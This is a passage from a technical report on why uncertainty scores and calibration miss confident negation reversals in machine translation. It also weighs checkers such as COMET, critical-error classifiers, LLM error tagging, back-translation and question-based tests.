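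These results suggest that models drop negations more easily than they add them, but they don't show that expectation is the reason. A better test would include sentences where the expected version is the negated one. If expectation causes reversals, models should sometimes translate "Take this medicine with alcohol" as a warning, which shouldn't happen if they simply drop negations.

Tang and colleagues recorded which negations their models got wrong, but not how much probability the models gave to the wrong translations, so even the observed causes may not produce confident errors.

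### Why calibration does not find the errors

Calibration isn't enough to find the errors, though it is a natural remedy to try for overconfidence. The table shows two invented scores for the 1,000 translations in the earlier example, ten of which are reversals. Score A is the perfectly calibrated score from that example, and score B is new.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.99 for all 1,000 segments | 0.82 for 50 segments, 0.999 for the other 950 |
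| Wrong translations | 10 | 9 among the 50, 1 among the 950 |
| Calibration | perfect | almost perfect |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| Errors found by checking 50 segments | 0.5 on average | 9 |

With score A, a reviewer who checks 100 segments finds one of the ten errors on average and has about a 35% chance of finding none. To find nine, the reviewer would typically have to check about 900 segments.

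In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) found that one uncertainty score can be better than another at separating right answers from wrong ones (measured by AUROC) but worse calibrated. They tested eight scores on multiple-choice questions about medical images, using 12 models that accept both images and text. For one of these models, Molmo-72B, the probability of the chosen option had the best AUROC, 0.60, but differed from the model's accuracy by 35 percentage points on average. A score based on the spread of repeated answers reduced that gap to 11 points, but its AUROC was only 0.55.

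Temperature scaling is a common way to improve calibration. An engineer collects outputs that people have marked as right or wrong, then finds the temperature $T$ that makes the confidences fit those marks best. If $c$ is the confidence that a translation is right, the new confidence is

$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\dfrac{1-c}{c}\right)^{1/T}}.$$

With a temperature of 2, for example, 0.99 becomes 0.91, 0.90 becomes 0.75 and 0.80 becomes 0.67. The scores are lower but their order is the same, and AUROC depends only on the order, so it doesn't change. The same is true of any other increasing function applied to every score. Each threshold on the old scores has a matching threshold on the new ones that flags exactly the same segments. With score A, all 1,000 segments would move to the same new value.

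Engineers can also apply the temperature to the whole vocabulary at each token, which can change how words at different positions rank by probability. Suppose one word has a probability of 0.50 and a single alternative has the other 0.50, while a word at another position has 0.45 and the rest is spread evenly over 55 alternatives. At a temperature of 0.5, the first word stays at 0.50 but the second rises to 0.97. This may improve the ranking or make it worse. But it can't separate the two German sentences in the earlier example, because a model that ignores "nicht" produces the same probabilities for both at every temperature.

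To get from score A to something like score B, the engineer needs new information about each segment. Sentence type is one simple source. If nine of the ten errors occur among 50 prohibitions, calibrating prohibitions separately would lower their confidence to 0.82. The translator could then check those 50 segments first, but the confidence scores still wouldn't show which of them are wrong.

### When models are calibrated over meanings

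Calibration limits how many confident errors a model can make. If a model's confidence is accurate, only about one in 100 of the translations it is 99% confident in will be wrong. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) studies when a model's confidence is accurate for the meaning of an answer rather than its exact wording.

They sample and group answers as for discrete semantic entropy, but take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In the earlier example with seven "Take" samples out of ten, the confidence in "Take" is 0.7. If the model is calibrated, the most common answer is right for 70% of the questions with a confidence of 0.7.

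Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation from how a base model learns: it is trained to give high probability to the text in its data. If a model has 70% confidence in a group of answers but is right about only 60% of them, shifting some probability away from those answers would reduce its training loss. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the loss. They then assume that training finds the adjustments that are easy for the model to learn.

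The paper argues that an adjustment is easy to learn when the model can estimate how likely each meaning is before it produces the first word. It uses this argument to predict when calibration should fail, and tests the predictions in over 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics questions, with 50 samples per question.

- Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with one billion parameters or fewer.
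- Models with further training to follow instructions were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In one family, a version that had only imitated example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, while a version that also learned from preferences between answers did not.
- Working through a mathematics problem step by step also upset calibration. Base models became underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but had only a modest share of the samples.

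The researchers didn't test translation. A translation model should often meet their condition, because a clear source sentence largely settles the meaning before the model writes the first word. But many current systems are language models that have had the kind of further training that can break calibration. The theory also concerns agreement with the training data, so if human translators dropped 1% of the negations in that data, a model could match the data perfectly and still assign a 1% probability to reversing a negated sentence.

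A model can also be well calibrated on average and still make rare errors with high confidence. The earlier estimates put reversed negations at 0.3% to 1.4% of segments. If a model gave all its translations a confidence of nearly 1 and reversed 1.4% of them, its average calibration error would be only about 1.4 percentage points, which is good calibration by most standards.

### When the right answer is missing

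The image study also tested a situation similar to a model that ignores "nicht". Fazla and colleagues replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the options is correct", which became the right answer. Accuracy fell by 12.3 to 32.7 percentage points across the 12 models, with the largest drop for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 42.2% to 9.5%. Average uncertainty rarely rose with the errors, and it fell for some combinations of model and uncertainty score.

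The extra option alone wasn't enough to cause this, since adding it while keeping the correct option lowered accuracy by at most 6.8 points. Some of the larger drop may still reflect a bias against choosing "None of the options is correct", an unusual answer. But the result shows that a model can be certain of the best of several bad options. Probabilities must add up to 1, so an option can get a high probability just because the others score lower. In the leaflet example, "Take" would get nearly all the probability if the model had effectively ruled out every warning.

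The uncertainty scores also tended to work worst where the models were least accurate. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate model, answered 69% of the questions about MRI scans correctly, and its scores separated right from wrong answers best on those questions. On endoscopy and tissue images, it was right about a third of the time, and every score had an AUROC of about 0.6 or lower. This pattern may not hold for translation. In tests by Fomicheva and colleagues, token probabilities predicted quality better for Nepali–English than for English–German, where the translations were usually good.

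Fazla and colleagues had more promising results when they tested whether uncertainty predicts which correct answers become wrong after the options change. Answers with higher uncertainty were more likely to do so. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the probability of the chosen option predicted these new errors with an AUROC of 0.80 when the correct option stayed and 0.65 when it was removed.

This suggests testing a translation by making small changes to its source. A developer could reword the German warning without changing its meaning, for instance by replacing "nicht mit Alkohol" ("not with alcohol") with "ohne Alkohol" ("without alcohol"). If some versions produce a warning and others a recommendation, the segment should go to a human translator. The test could expose a reversal that depends on one construction, even if the model repeats the error in every sample. It wouldn't help if the model reversed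 every version.

### Raw scores before normalisation

A language model first computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts these scores to probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{z_v}},$$

where $z_w$ is the raw score of token $w$. This step removes some information. Suppose "Take" has a raw score of 20 and "Do" has 16, with all other tokens far below. The probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02. They are the same if the raw scores are 8 and 4, because only the differences matter.

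Ma and colleagues argue that the lost information can indicate whether the model has had enough training on similar material. Earlier work on detecting unfamiliar inputs found higher raw scores for familiar ones. In their method, the software samples $n$ answers and groups them by meaning, as for semantic entropy. It then computes an energy for each group $C_k$:

$$E_k = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in C_k}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} z_{i,t},$$

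where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$ and $z_{i,t}$ is the raw score of its token at position $t$. A higher energy means more uncertainty. If all the answers share one meaning, the energy is just the average raw score with its sign reversed, so it can vary even when semantic entropy is always 0.

Ma and colleagues compared the two measures on questions in Chinese and English. Across all questions, energy raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06. The table covers only the unanimous answers, on which semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.5. The last column gives the share of wrong answers that an alarm would catch if it also flagged 5% of the correct ones.

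| Model and question set | Unanimous answers that were wrong | AUROC of energy | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese SimpleQA | 44% | 0.67 | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 25% | 0.62 | 13% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese SimpleQA | 23% | 0.59 | 12% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 14% | 0.66 | 17% |

The raw scores therefore contain a little information that the probabilities lack. If the method worked equally well on 1,000 translations with ten confident reversals, it would find one or two of them and also flag about 50 correct translations.

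An energy-based uncertainty estimate may well do worse on reversals. Raw scores are supposed to be low for unfamiliar material, which makes sense for an obscure trivia question. But "Take this medicine with" is a very familiar phrase, so its raw scores could be high even in a reversed sentence. The energy is also averaged over tokens, so one doubtful word would have little effect in a long segment.

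A more basic problem is that the usual training loss doesn't determine the overall level of the raw scores, because adding the same number to every score at a position leaves the probabilities unchanged. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that raw scores are not strictly energies, and attribute the useful pattern to side effects of how engineers initialise and regularise the network. Developers would therefore have to test the method again for each model. They also need direct access to the raw scores, which a service that hides token probabilities is unlikely to provide.

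### Looking for negation inside the model

The raw scores come from the last step of the computation. Earlier internal states might still contain a negation that the translation lacks. If so, software could compare those states with the output.

Tang and colleagues looked for a signal of dropped negation in older Chinese–English models, in which an encoder turns the source into internal states and a decoder produces the translation from them. For each word it produces, the decoder assigns attention weights to the source words, which control how much it draws on each one. If a model drops a negation because the decoder draws too little on the source's "not", a low attention weight on that word could flag the error.

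The attention a model gave to a source negation was only weakly correlated with whether it translated the negation correctly. The correlation was at most 0.15 from English into Chinese and 0.23 from Chinese into English. When the model translated negations correctly by itself, the attention weights on them ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, which covered most of the weights on the negations it dropped. The source negation did receive much more attention when the researchers forced the model to produce the correct human translation than when the model dropped the negation, but an alarm can't use this comparison because it requires a correct translation.

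Raw attention weights can mislead because each layer mixes information from many words. Tang and colleagues therefore also used attention flow, which traces the connections through all the layers back to the source word. From English into Chinese, the flow from the last decoder layer was 0.77 for translated negations and 0.78 for dropped ones. From Chinese into English it was 0.82 and 0.72, but its correlation with whether the negation was translated was still only 0.07. They concluded that the information had reached the decoder and that attention held little promise for detecting dropped negations.

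The correlations probably make the signal look weaker than it was, because dropped negations were rare. If 5% of the negations were dropped, for example, even perfect separation would give a correlation of only 0.38, and a correlation of 0.23 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.8. But 0.23 was the highest of several correlations and was probably based on few dropped negations, so it may have been due to chance. The study didn't find a usable signal, but it was too small to rule one out.

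Attention also measures only how much information passes from one place to another. To find out what the internal states contain, Tang and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, to pick out negation words from them. On test sentences, the probe reached an F1 score of 0.70 with encoder states and 0.47 with decoder states. The probe did worse on sentences whose negation the model had mistranslated, which suggests that some errors are reflected in the encoder states. However, this comparison left out dropped negations, the most common error in most translation directions.

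The negation direction that Nguyen and colleagues later found in six language models is a much clearer representation of negation. To compute it, they recorded a model's internal states at the verb, or other predicate, for 150 pairs of sentences such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". The direction is the average difference:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{neg}} - h_i^{\text{pos}}\right),$$

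where $h_i^{\text{neg}}$ and $h_i^{\text{pos}}$ are the states for the two sentences in pair $i$. During translation, the researchers add or subtract a multiple of $d$ at the source words.

Using a direction computed from the source language inserted a negation in 60% to 99% of translations and removed one in 75% to 100%, depending on the model and language. A direction computed from English also worked on Vietnamese, French and Chinese. The directions from different languages were similar, with cosine similarities between 0.48 and 0.82.

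The direction represents more than the word "not". Subtracting it reversed the meaning of 30 of the 44 translations that had expressed a Chinese negation with a word such as "unwilling".

The researchers also trained simple probes to detect from the internal states whether a source sentence was negated. In the middle layers, the probes classified all the short test sentences correctly, and most also worked well on the other languages. In Gemma-3-4B, a single component of the internal states responded to "not" or "cannot" in all 150 negated English sentences and in none of the affirmative ones.

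These findings don't contradict those of Tang and colleagues. The older study tested whether attention differed between failures and successes, while the newer one examined how models represent negation when they translate it correctly. The models also differ greatly in size and training.

### From control to detection

Being able to control negation doesn't yet provide a way to detect errors. Nguyen and colleagues tested their method only on sentences whose polarity the model had preserved before they intervened. This kept them from mistaking the model's own errors for effects of the intervention, but it also excluded the cases that a detector has to find.

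To flag a reversed meaning, a detector has to compare the source with the translation. A model can translate the same German warning as "Do not take this medicine with alcohol" or "Take this medicine with alcohol", and a probe that correctly detects negation in the source will give the same result for both. Whether the comparison can catch the error depends on where the negation was lost.

| Polarity in the source's internal states | Polarity of the translation | Result for a negated source |
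|---|---|---|
| negated | negated | correct translation, no alarm |
| negated | affirmative | reversal, alarm |
| affirmative | affirmative | reversal, no alarm |

In the last row, the model lost the negation while processing the source, so its internal states match the wrong translation. Tang and colleagues' attention results suggest that the negation often remains after this stage, but they measured how it flows through much older models and didn't probe the models' internal states when the negation was dropped.

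The size of the interventions is another reason for caution. Nguyen and colleagues added or subtracted two, four or six times the average difference between negated and affirmative sentences. Changes that large can alter the translation even if ordinary variation along the same direction is unrelated to ordinary errors. They also found that probes worked well in many more layers than interventions did, so the information can be present in a layer where changing it has little effect on the output.

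A direct test would use reversals that a model produced naturally and the same model's correct translations of similar sentences. Researchers would record the model's internal states for each source sentence, then feed the translation back in as a new source and record those states too. Because the negation direction is similar across languages, they could measure both sentences along it and use the difference as the score. Longer segments would need a separate comparison for each clause, since one clause may be negated and another not.

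Errors induced by intervening on the model would be a poor substitute for natural ones. Subtracting the negation direction at one layer makes the model treat the source as affirmative from that layer on, so every such error would resemble the last row of the table. The detector might then appear useless even if it worked on natural reversals.

Collecting enough natural reversals would take a lot of work. Nguyen and colleagues' short sentences produced at most five in 600 translations, so finding 100 would require around 12,000 translations, or more if some of the five weren't real reversals. Nguyen and colleagues derived their direction only from explicit negation words. Swapped roles, reversed comparisons and most antonyms would need separate directions, which may not exist.

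The most informative result would be the AUROC on segments where all samples have the same meaning, because semantic entropy cannot distinguish reversed translations from correct ones there. The correct translations in this group should include harmless rewordings such as "unwilling" for "not willing". If the AUROC is close to 0.5, the states along this direction give no more warning than the output does. If it is high, the researchers should compare it with the AUROC of a separate checker that reads only the source and the finished translation. A score from inside the model would be worth the extra work only if it caught reversals that the checker missed.

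## Checking the translation against its source

The scores described so far measure how a translation model spreads its probability. A checker compares the finished translation with its source. Even if the translation model fails to account for "nicht", the checker can still distinguish a mistranslated warning from a correctly translated recommendation, because it processes the German sentence again.

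Checking a translation against its source helps only if the checker doesn't make the same mistake as the translator. Suppose a system reverses the meaning of 14 of 1,000 segments, and a checker misses 10% of reversals on a general test. If those 14 segments are no harder than usual for the checker, 1.4 reversals go undetected on average. But if both models fail on the same rare constructions, the checker might miss 60% of the 14, and 8.4 would go undetected. The developer therefore needs to know the checker's miss rate on the translator's reversals, which none of the tests below measures.

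### Trained quality estimation

COMET is a widely used family of models that score translation quality. An encoder converts the source and the translation into embeddings, and a further layer turns these into a score. The models learn to predict the ratings that people gave to a large set of translations. Some versions also use a human reference translation, which isn't available when an alarm checks a new translation. A later model, xCOMET, also marks the words it predicts are wrong and labels each error minor, major or critical. A developer can flag a segment when its score is too low or when xCOMET marks a serious error in it.

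In *Pushing the Right Buttons*, Kanojia, Fomicheva and colleagues (2021) tested whether such models detect a lost negation. They took English translations that people had rated highly, edited them automatically and compared the scores before and after. Some edits kept the meaning, such as removing punctuation, and others changed it, such as deleting "not". The best models of the time generally reacted more to changes in meaning, but they did not reliably detect deleted negations.

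In one example, a man says he "had not intended to offend Buddhism" by posting an image. The original translation scored 0.83, and deleting "not" lowered the score only to 0.82. An accidentally repeated word lowered it slightly more, to 0.81. The model also gave 0.83 to the untranslated Russian source when the researchers submitted it as the translation. In another example, replacing the punctuation marks at random lowered the score from 0.81 to 0.69. A threshold that caught the reversal about Buddhism would therefore also flag many harmless errors.

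*Issue #165*, a blog post about the study by the translation company RWS, adds that the best model also had trouble with antonyms, though less than with negation. The model may have caught some antonyms because the automatic swaps produced odd English, such as "recall an apology", rather than because it recognized the reversed meaning.

A model can also detect an error but give it too little weight. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, studied this with numbers and names. They drew 100 translations of each sentence and used a similarity measure to pick the one most similar to the rest. With COMET as the measure, the chosen translation sometimes had a wrong number even though most of the samples had the right one. In one chosen translation, a musician left his band in 1980 instead of 1970. With one version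 of COMET, 7.2% of the numbers were wrong, and with another, 16.6% were, compared with 4.6% for a measure based on matching characters.

Yet in an earlier WMT test, COMET had mostly scored a correct translation higher than one with swapped numbers. Both results can hold because COMET lowers the score for a wrong number, but other differences between translations can easily outweigh that. An alarm has the same problem because it applies one threshold to many different segments. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET on artificial errors, which reduced the weakness but did not remove it. Their study doesn't cover negation, and their version of COMET compared each translation with another translation as well as with the source.

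### Critical error classifiers

A quality score combines style, grammar and meaning, whereas critical error detection covers only harmful changes of meaning. To build a classifier that detects these errors, a developer collects source texts with their translations, has people label the translations that contain such errors, and trains a model to predict the label from both texts. A large language model can also detect them without this training if the prompt describes the task.

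*Towards Reliable Machine Translation* compares five trained encoders with six language models on the WMT 2021, WMT 2022 and SynCED-EnDe datasets described earlier. The zero-shot prompt describes the task without examples, and the few-shot prompt adds eight labelled examples. The researchers also fine-tuned three of the language models on 171,511 pairs from all three datasets.

Their main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). With $TP$ for errors caught, $FN$ for errors missed, $FP$ for false alarms and $TN$ for correct translations accepted, it is

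$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

A value of 1 means every answer is right, 0 is no better than chance, and −1 means every answer is wrong. Because most of the translations are correct, a classifier that accepts all of them would have high accuracy, but it gains nothing from this on the measure used here.

| Model | WMT 2021 | WMT 2022 | SynCED-EnDe |
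|---|---|---|---|
| mmBERT, trained encoder | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| XLM-R-large, trained encoder | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B, zero-shot | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, zero-shot | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
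| LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, fine-tuned | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.95 |

Fine-tuning helped greatly on WMT 2022, which supplied 91% of the training pairs. On WMT 2021, the best model scored only 0.51. These scores combine all five kinds of critical error, so they don't show how well any model detects a flipped negation.

The paper also reports F1 scores for each class, which let us estimate how many errors each model missed and how many false alarms it raised. On WMT 2021, zero-shot GPT-4o and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini both caught about 70% of the errors, but GPT-4o flagged about a third of the correct translations and GPT-4o-mini only about 17%. The fine-tuned model's higher MCC therefore reflects fewer false alarms rather than more errors found. On WMT 2022, zero-shot GPT-4o caught well over 90% of the errors, but nearly two thirds of its alarms were false.

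For zero-shot GPT-4o on SynCED-EnDe, the reported F1 scores imply an MCC of about 0.92 rather than 0.95. This discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison between datasets.

### Why the constructed errors were easier

The share of errors in each dataset explains part of the gap. Let $s$ be the share of errors that a classifier catches, $t$ the share of correct translations it accepts, $\pi$ the share of segments with an error, and $q$ the share it flags. Then

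$$\mathrm{MCC} = (s + t - 1)\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}}.$$

A classifier with $s = t = 0.975$ scores 0.95 on SynCED-EnDe, where half the segments contain an error. With the same $s$ and $t$, it would score 0.81 on WMT 2022, where 5.5% of segments contain an error, and 0.94 on WMT 2021, where about 28% do. Class balance therefore explains about a third of GPT-4o's drop on WMT 2022 and almost none of its drop to 0.33 on WMT 2021.

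Noisy labels probably also lower scores on WMT 2021. People disagree about which changes are harmful, and even a perfect classifier can't match wrong labels. But if label errors were random, more than a fifth of the labels would have to be wrong to lower a perfect classifier's score to 0.51. That seems high for a majority vote among three people, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

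The paper's explanation is that WMT 2021 contains subtler changes of meaning, while SynCED-EnDe has cleaner labels and stronger cues. The zero-shot results support this, because GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3-70B were not trained on SynCED-EnDe and so could not have learned from it to spot traces of the editing. GPT-4o might recognise its own edits, since it inserted the errors, but LLaMA did equally well. The simplest explanation is that most of the inserted errors are obvious to any strong model that compares the translation with its source.

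Features specific to the dataset may matter more on WMT 2022, where two trained encoders reached 0.87 and 0.88 while no language model without fine-tuning exceeded 0.62. The encoders must have learned something beyond a general ability to compare meanings, possibly the contest's definition of a critical error. But a prompt that listed the five categories and told GPT-4o to accept a translation when in doubt raised its score from 0.33 to 0.41 on WMT 2021 and lowered it from 0.55 to 0.48 on WMT 2022. The definition alone therefore doesn't account for the difference. Traces of how the errors arose could help explain it, as could ordinary translation errors that the 2022 labels count as acceptable.

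A developer can test for such shortcuts by removing the source from the classifier's input. Kanojia and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that estimate translation quality did very well with only the source or only the translation. On the leaflet, a classifier could flag "Take this medicine with alcohol" just because the advice sounds dangerous. It would then also flag a correct translation of a German sentence that recommends alcohol. If a classifier still finds reversals without the source, it is relying on plausibility and will probably miss reversals that sound reasonable.

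### Language models that mark errors

GPT-4o is an old model by now. Tests of newer ones mostly use a harder task, in which the model has to mark where each error is. Yeom, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Tagged Span Annotation for Detecting Translation Errors in Reasoning LLMs*, describe one procedure:

1. The prompt contains the source and the translation, with a few worked examples.
2. The model copies the translation and puts numbered tags around each error. If something is missing, it inserts an empty pair of tags at that point.
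3. For each number, it gives a severity and a category, such as "major" and "omission".

For the output "You must take this medicine together with alcohol", the model should put an empty pair of tags after "must" and label the missing "not" a major omission. This helps a human translator more than a low score would, because it shows where to look.

Yeom and colleagues used o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to mark errors in about 39,700 segments translated from English into six languages. Measured against the characters that people had marked, its average F1 was 27%, compared with 17% for xCOMET-XXL, which was also given a reference translation. Using o3 cost an estimated $3.50 per 1,000 segments. They instructed o3 to mark an error only when confident. Without this instruction, recall rose from 32% to 38% and precision fell from 27% to 22%. A developer looking for rare reversals might prefer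 the version with higher recall.

Language models also do better in other studies, but each study matches the marks differently, so the figures aren't comparable across studies. GPT-5.2 reached an F1 of 0.55 on the benchmark translations described earlier, while Thellmann and colleagues measured 0.28 for xCOMET-XXL. In spot checks, GPT-5.2 sometimes missed subtle differences in meaning. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 8% and 18% for Gemini-3-Flash in three translation directions. These scores are low, but two people marking the same translations agreed only 30% to 37% by the same measure.

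These results provide little evidence about whether models can detect lost negations. The scoring rules that Yeom and colleagues and Guttmann and colleagues used don't count omissions, because a missing word occupies no characters in the translation. A model would get the same score whether it found every dropped "not" or none of them.

A later challenge set has a similar limitation. Thellmann and colleagues built it from an existing collection, Span-ACES, and each of its 1,407 translations contains one deliberate error. When the models' marks didn't have to begin and end exactly where the errors did, Mistral-Large found 71% of the errors of meaning, GPT-4o-mini 55% and LLaMA-4 36%. These figures combine many kinds of error and don't show how the models did on negation.

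The closest figure for a recent model is 6.3%, the rate at which people disagreed with GPT-5.6 Terra about clean reversals. That task was easier than checking a translation, because both texts were in the same language and the only question was whether the meaning was reversed. A developer could also narrow the translation judge's question by asking only whether each clause reverses the source, but none of these studies tests such a prompt on natural reversals.

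Guttmann and colleagues also provide indirect evidence about whether models make the same mistakes. They compared the errors marked by Gemma-3-27b, an open Google model, with those marked by people and by Gemini-3-Flash.

| Translation direction | Agreement with people (F1) | Agreement with Gemini-3-Flash (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Czech–German | 10% | 21% |
| English–Italian | 11% | 19% |
| English–Ukrainian | 6% | 20% |

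Gemma and Gemini agreed with each other about two to three times as well as Gemma agreed with people. That could mean they miss the same errors, which would make one less useful for checking the other. But Gemini may also have marked many more errors than people did, which makes a match more likely. Models from the same company may be more alike than models from different companies. The comparison doesn't show how common shared errors are, but it is a reason to measure them directly.

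### Translating back

Back-translation turns the problem into a comparison within one language. A second system translates the output back into the source language, and an equivalence test compares the result with the original source. For the leaflet, the steps are:

1. The source says "Nehmen Sie dieses Medikament nicht mit Alkohol ein".
2. The first system produces "Take this medicine with alcohol."
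3. The second system translates this into "Nehmen Sie dieses Medikament mit Alkohol ein".
4. The equivalence test finds that "nicht" is missing and flags the segment.

A person who knows only German can check the last step. But the second system can also make mistakes, which gives four possible outcomes.

| First translation | Back-translation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not take…" | with "nicht" | correct translation, no alarm |
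| "Do not take…" | without "nicht" | correct translation, false alarm |
| "Take…" | without "nicht" | reversal, alarm |
| "Take…" | with "nicht" | reversal, no alarm |

In the last row, the second system restores the lost "not". This could happen if its training data contained many warnings about alcohol and it produced the usual warning instead of translating the sentence it received. The back-translation would then match the source perfectly, and the dangerous translation would pass the check.

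Such restorations should be rarer than false alarms, because translation models drop negations more easily than they add them. In an invented example, the first system translates 1,000 prohibitions and reverses 50. The second system, translating back, drops 5% of negations and wrongly adds one to 0.5% of affirmative sentences. Back-translation would miss about one reversal in every four such batches, but each batch would produce about 48 false alarms. Misses become more likely when the first system adds a negation. If it turns "the tablets are safe" into "the tablets are not safe", the second system may drop the "not" and hide the mistake.

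The calculation assumes the two systems' mistakes are unrelated. In the Lithuanian court report, the first system translated an acquittal as a conviction. If the second system has learned the same false link between the two words, it will turn "conviction" back into the Lithuanian word for acquittal, and the errors will cancel out. A back-translator with different training data is therefore safer than the first system run in reverse.

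The equivalence test still has to detect small differences. For the sentence in which the patient phones the doctor, the mistranslation might back-translate as "Der Arzt ruft den Patienten an". This uses nearly the same words as "Den Arzt ruft der Patient an" but reverses the roles. A test based on general similarity may accept it, for the same reasons that similarity scores miss a "not" when comparing samples.

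### Asking questions about both texts

Ki, Duh and Carpuat designed a method for English speakers who can't read the translation they need to approve. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *ASKQE*, generate questions about the source and check whether the back-translation gives the same answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4o lists simple facts stated in the source, and an entailment model removes any that contradict it.
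2. LLaMA-3 70B writes questions from the source and the remaining facts.
3. The same model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from a back-translation by Google Translate.
4. A program measures how similar the two answers are and averages the result over all questions.

The published version works only with English sources, but the steps would be the same for the German leaflet. The questions and answers below are invented and written in English.

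| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the back-translation | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should patients take this medicine with alcohol? | No | Yes | 0 |
| What is the instruction about? | This medicine | This medicine | 1 |
| What drink does the instruction mention? | Alcohol | Alcohol | 1 |

The two answers to the first question expose the reversal and show a person exactly what is wrong, but the average score is 0.67, which is not unusual. Ki and colleagues tested the method on natural errors in biomedical translations. When they measured similarity by shared words, translations with a critical error averaged 0.69 and those with at most a neutral error averaged 0.74. When they counted only identical answers as matches, the averages were 0.38 and 0.43, so the reversed leaflet would score higher than a typical harmless translation.

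If the model doesn't write the first question, the average is 1 and the reversal goes undetected. Only 16% of the questions in their other dataset asked whether something was true. Most of the rest asked for quantities, definitions, causes or procedures. A question such as "What should patients not take with this medicine?" may not help, because the obvious answer from either text is "alcohol".

Ki and colleagues also simulated a user who accepts translations with at most minor errors and rejects the rest. Their method made the right decision for 76% of the biomedical translations, compared with 69% for a score based on back-translation alone and 64% for xCOMET. But the 76% is less impressive next to the 74% achieved by a rule that rejected translations only at five mismatched answers. That rule probably accepted nearly everything, since the method asked an average of 3.4 questions per segment.

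Lowering the limit to one mismatch reduced accuracy to 42%, presumably because answers often differ in harmless ways. But a reversal may change only one answer, so an alarm has to react to a single mismatch and needs a stricter way to compare answers than checking for shared words. A developer could have the model write at least one yes-or-no question for each clause and flag the segment whenever "yes" becomes "no". The translator would see that question and both answers instead of the average.

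The method also depends on the back-translation. If the back-translation restores a "nicht" that the translation dropped, every question will get the same answer from the source and the back-translation. Ki and colleagues hypothesise that a good back-translation system is unlikely to hide errors and will at worst add new ones. The reasoning about dropped negations gives the hypothesis some support, but their main experiments don't test it.

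### The checker's own uncertainty

A checker can also report how uncertain its judgement is. *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation* does this for COMET either by running it many times with dropout on or by training several copies from different random starting points. Both methods give a set of scores with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, from which the researchers compute an interval for the true quality.

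*Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation* (2021) includes a Russian translation that changed "that will not work" to "that's not willing to work". Human judges gave it −0.815 on a standardised scale, but COMET gave it 0.586. With uncertainty included, the mean was 0.149 and the interval ran from −0.92 to 1.22. A good translation of the same sentence had a much narrower interval, from 0.67 to 1.37. In this case, the wide interval was a warning that COMET's score might be wrong.

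Over whole datasets, the warning was weaker. The correlation between COMET's uncertainty and the size of its error was between 0.02 and 0.48 on nine language pairs with ordinary human ratings. On two pairs with more careful ratings by error type, it was between 0.26 and 0.41. The researchers also tried to find the worst 2% of English–German translations. Instead of ranking them by score alone, they ranked them by the probability that quality was below a threshold $\theta$:

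$$P(\text{quality} < \theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta - \mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This found more of the worst translations as the number of segments checked increased. But the worst translations include every sort of error, and the test didn't look at reversals separately.

This method may work less well on reversals. In the example about Buddhism, deleting "not" hardly changed the quality model's score. If a checker has largely ignored negation in training, it will probably do so in every dropout run, and the reversed sentence will get a narrow interval around a high score. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. A correct but unusual translation with a mean score of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has a 37% probability of scoring below it. For a fluent reversal with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation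 of 0.1, the probability is about 0.003%, so the alarm would flag the correct translation first.

More recent checkers based on language models often combine several answers. According to Guttmann and colleagues, one leading method averages ten judgements. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* uses a majority vote of three, which helped some models much more than others. On WMT 2022, GPT-OSS-120B scored at most 0.35 with a single answer but 0.52 with voting. GPT-4o scored 0.48 with voting, the same as with a single answer to the detailed prompt. Voting can remove mistakes that vary from run to run, but the share of votes, like semantic entropy, can't reveal a mistake that the model repeats.

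None of these studies shows whether the intervals are wider for reversals that the checker misses. A developer could test this with the set of reversals and harmless edits described earlier. The intervals should be clearly wider for reversals that receive a good score than for harmless edits. If the widths are about the same, sending uncertain cases to a person won't catch the reversals that the checker missed.

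## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the whole system

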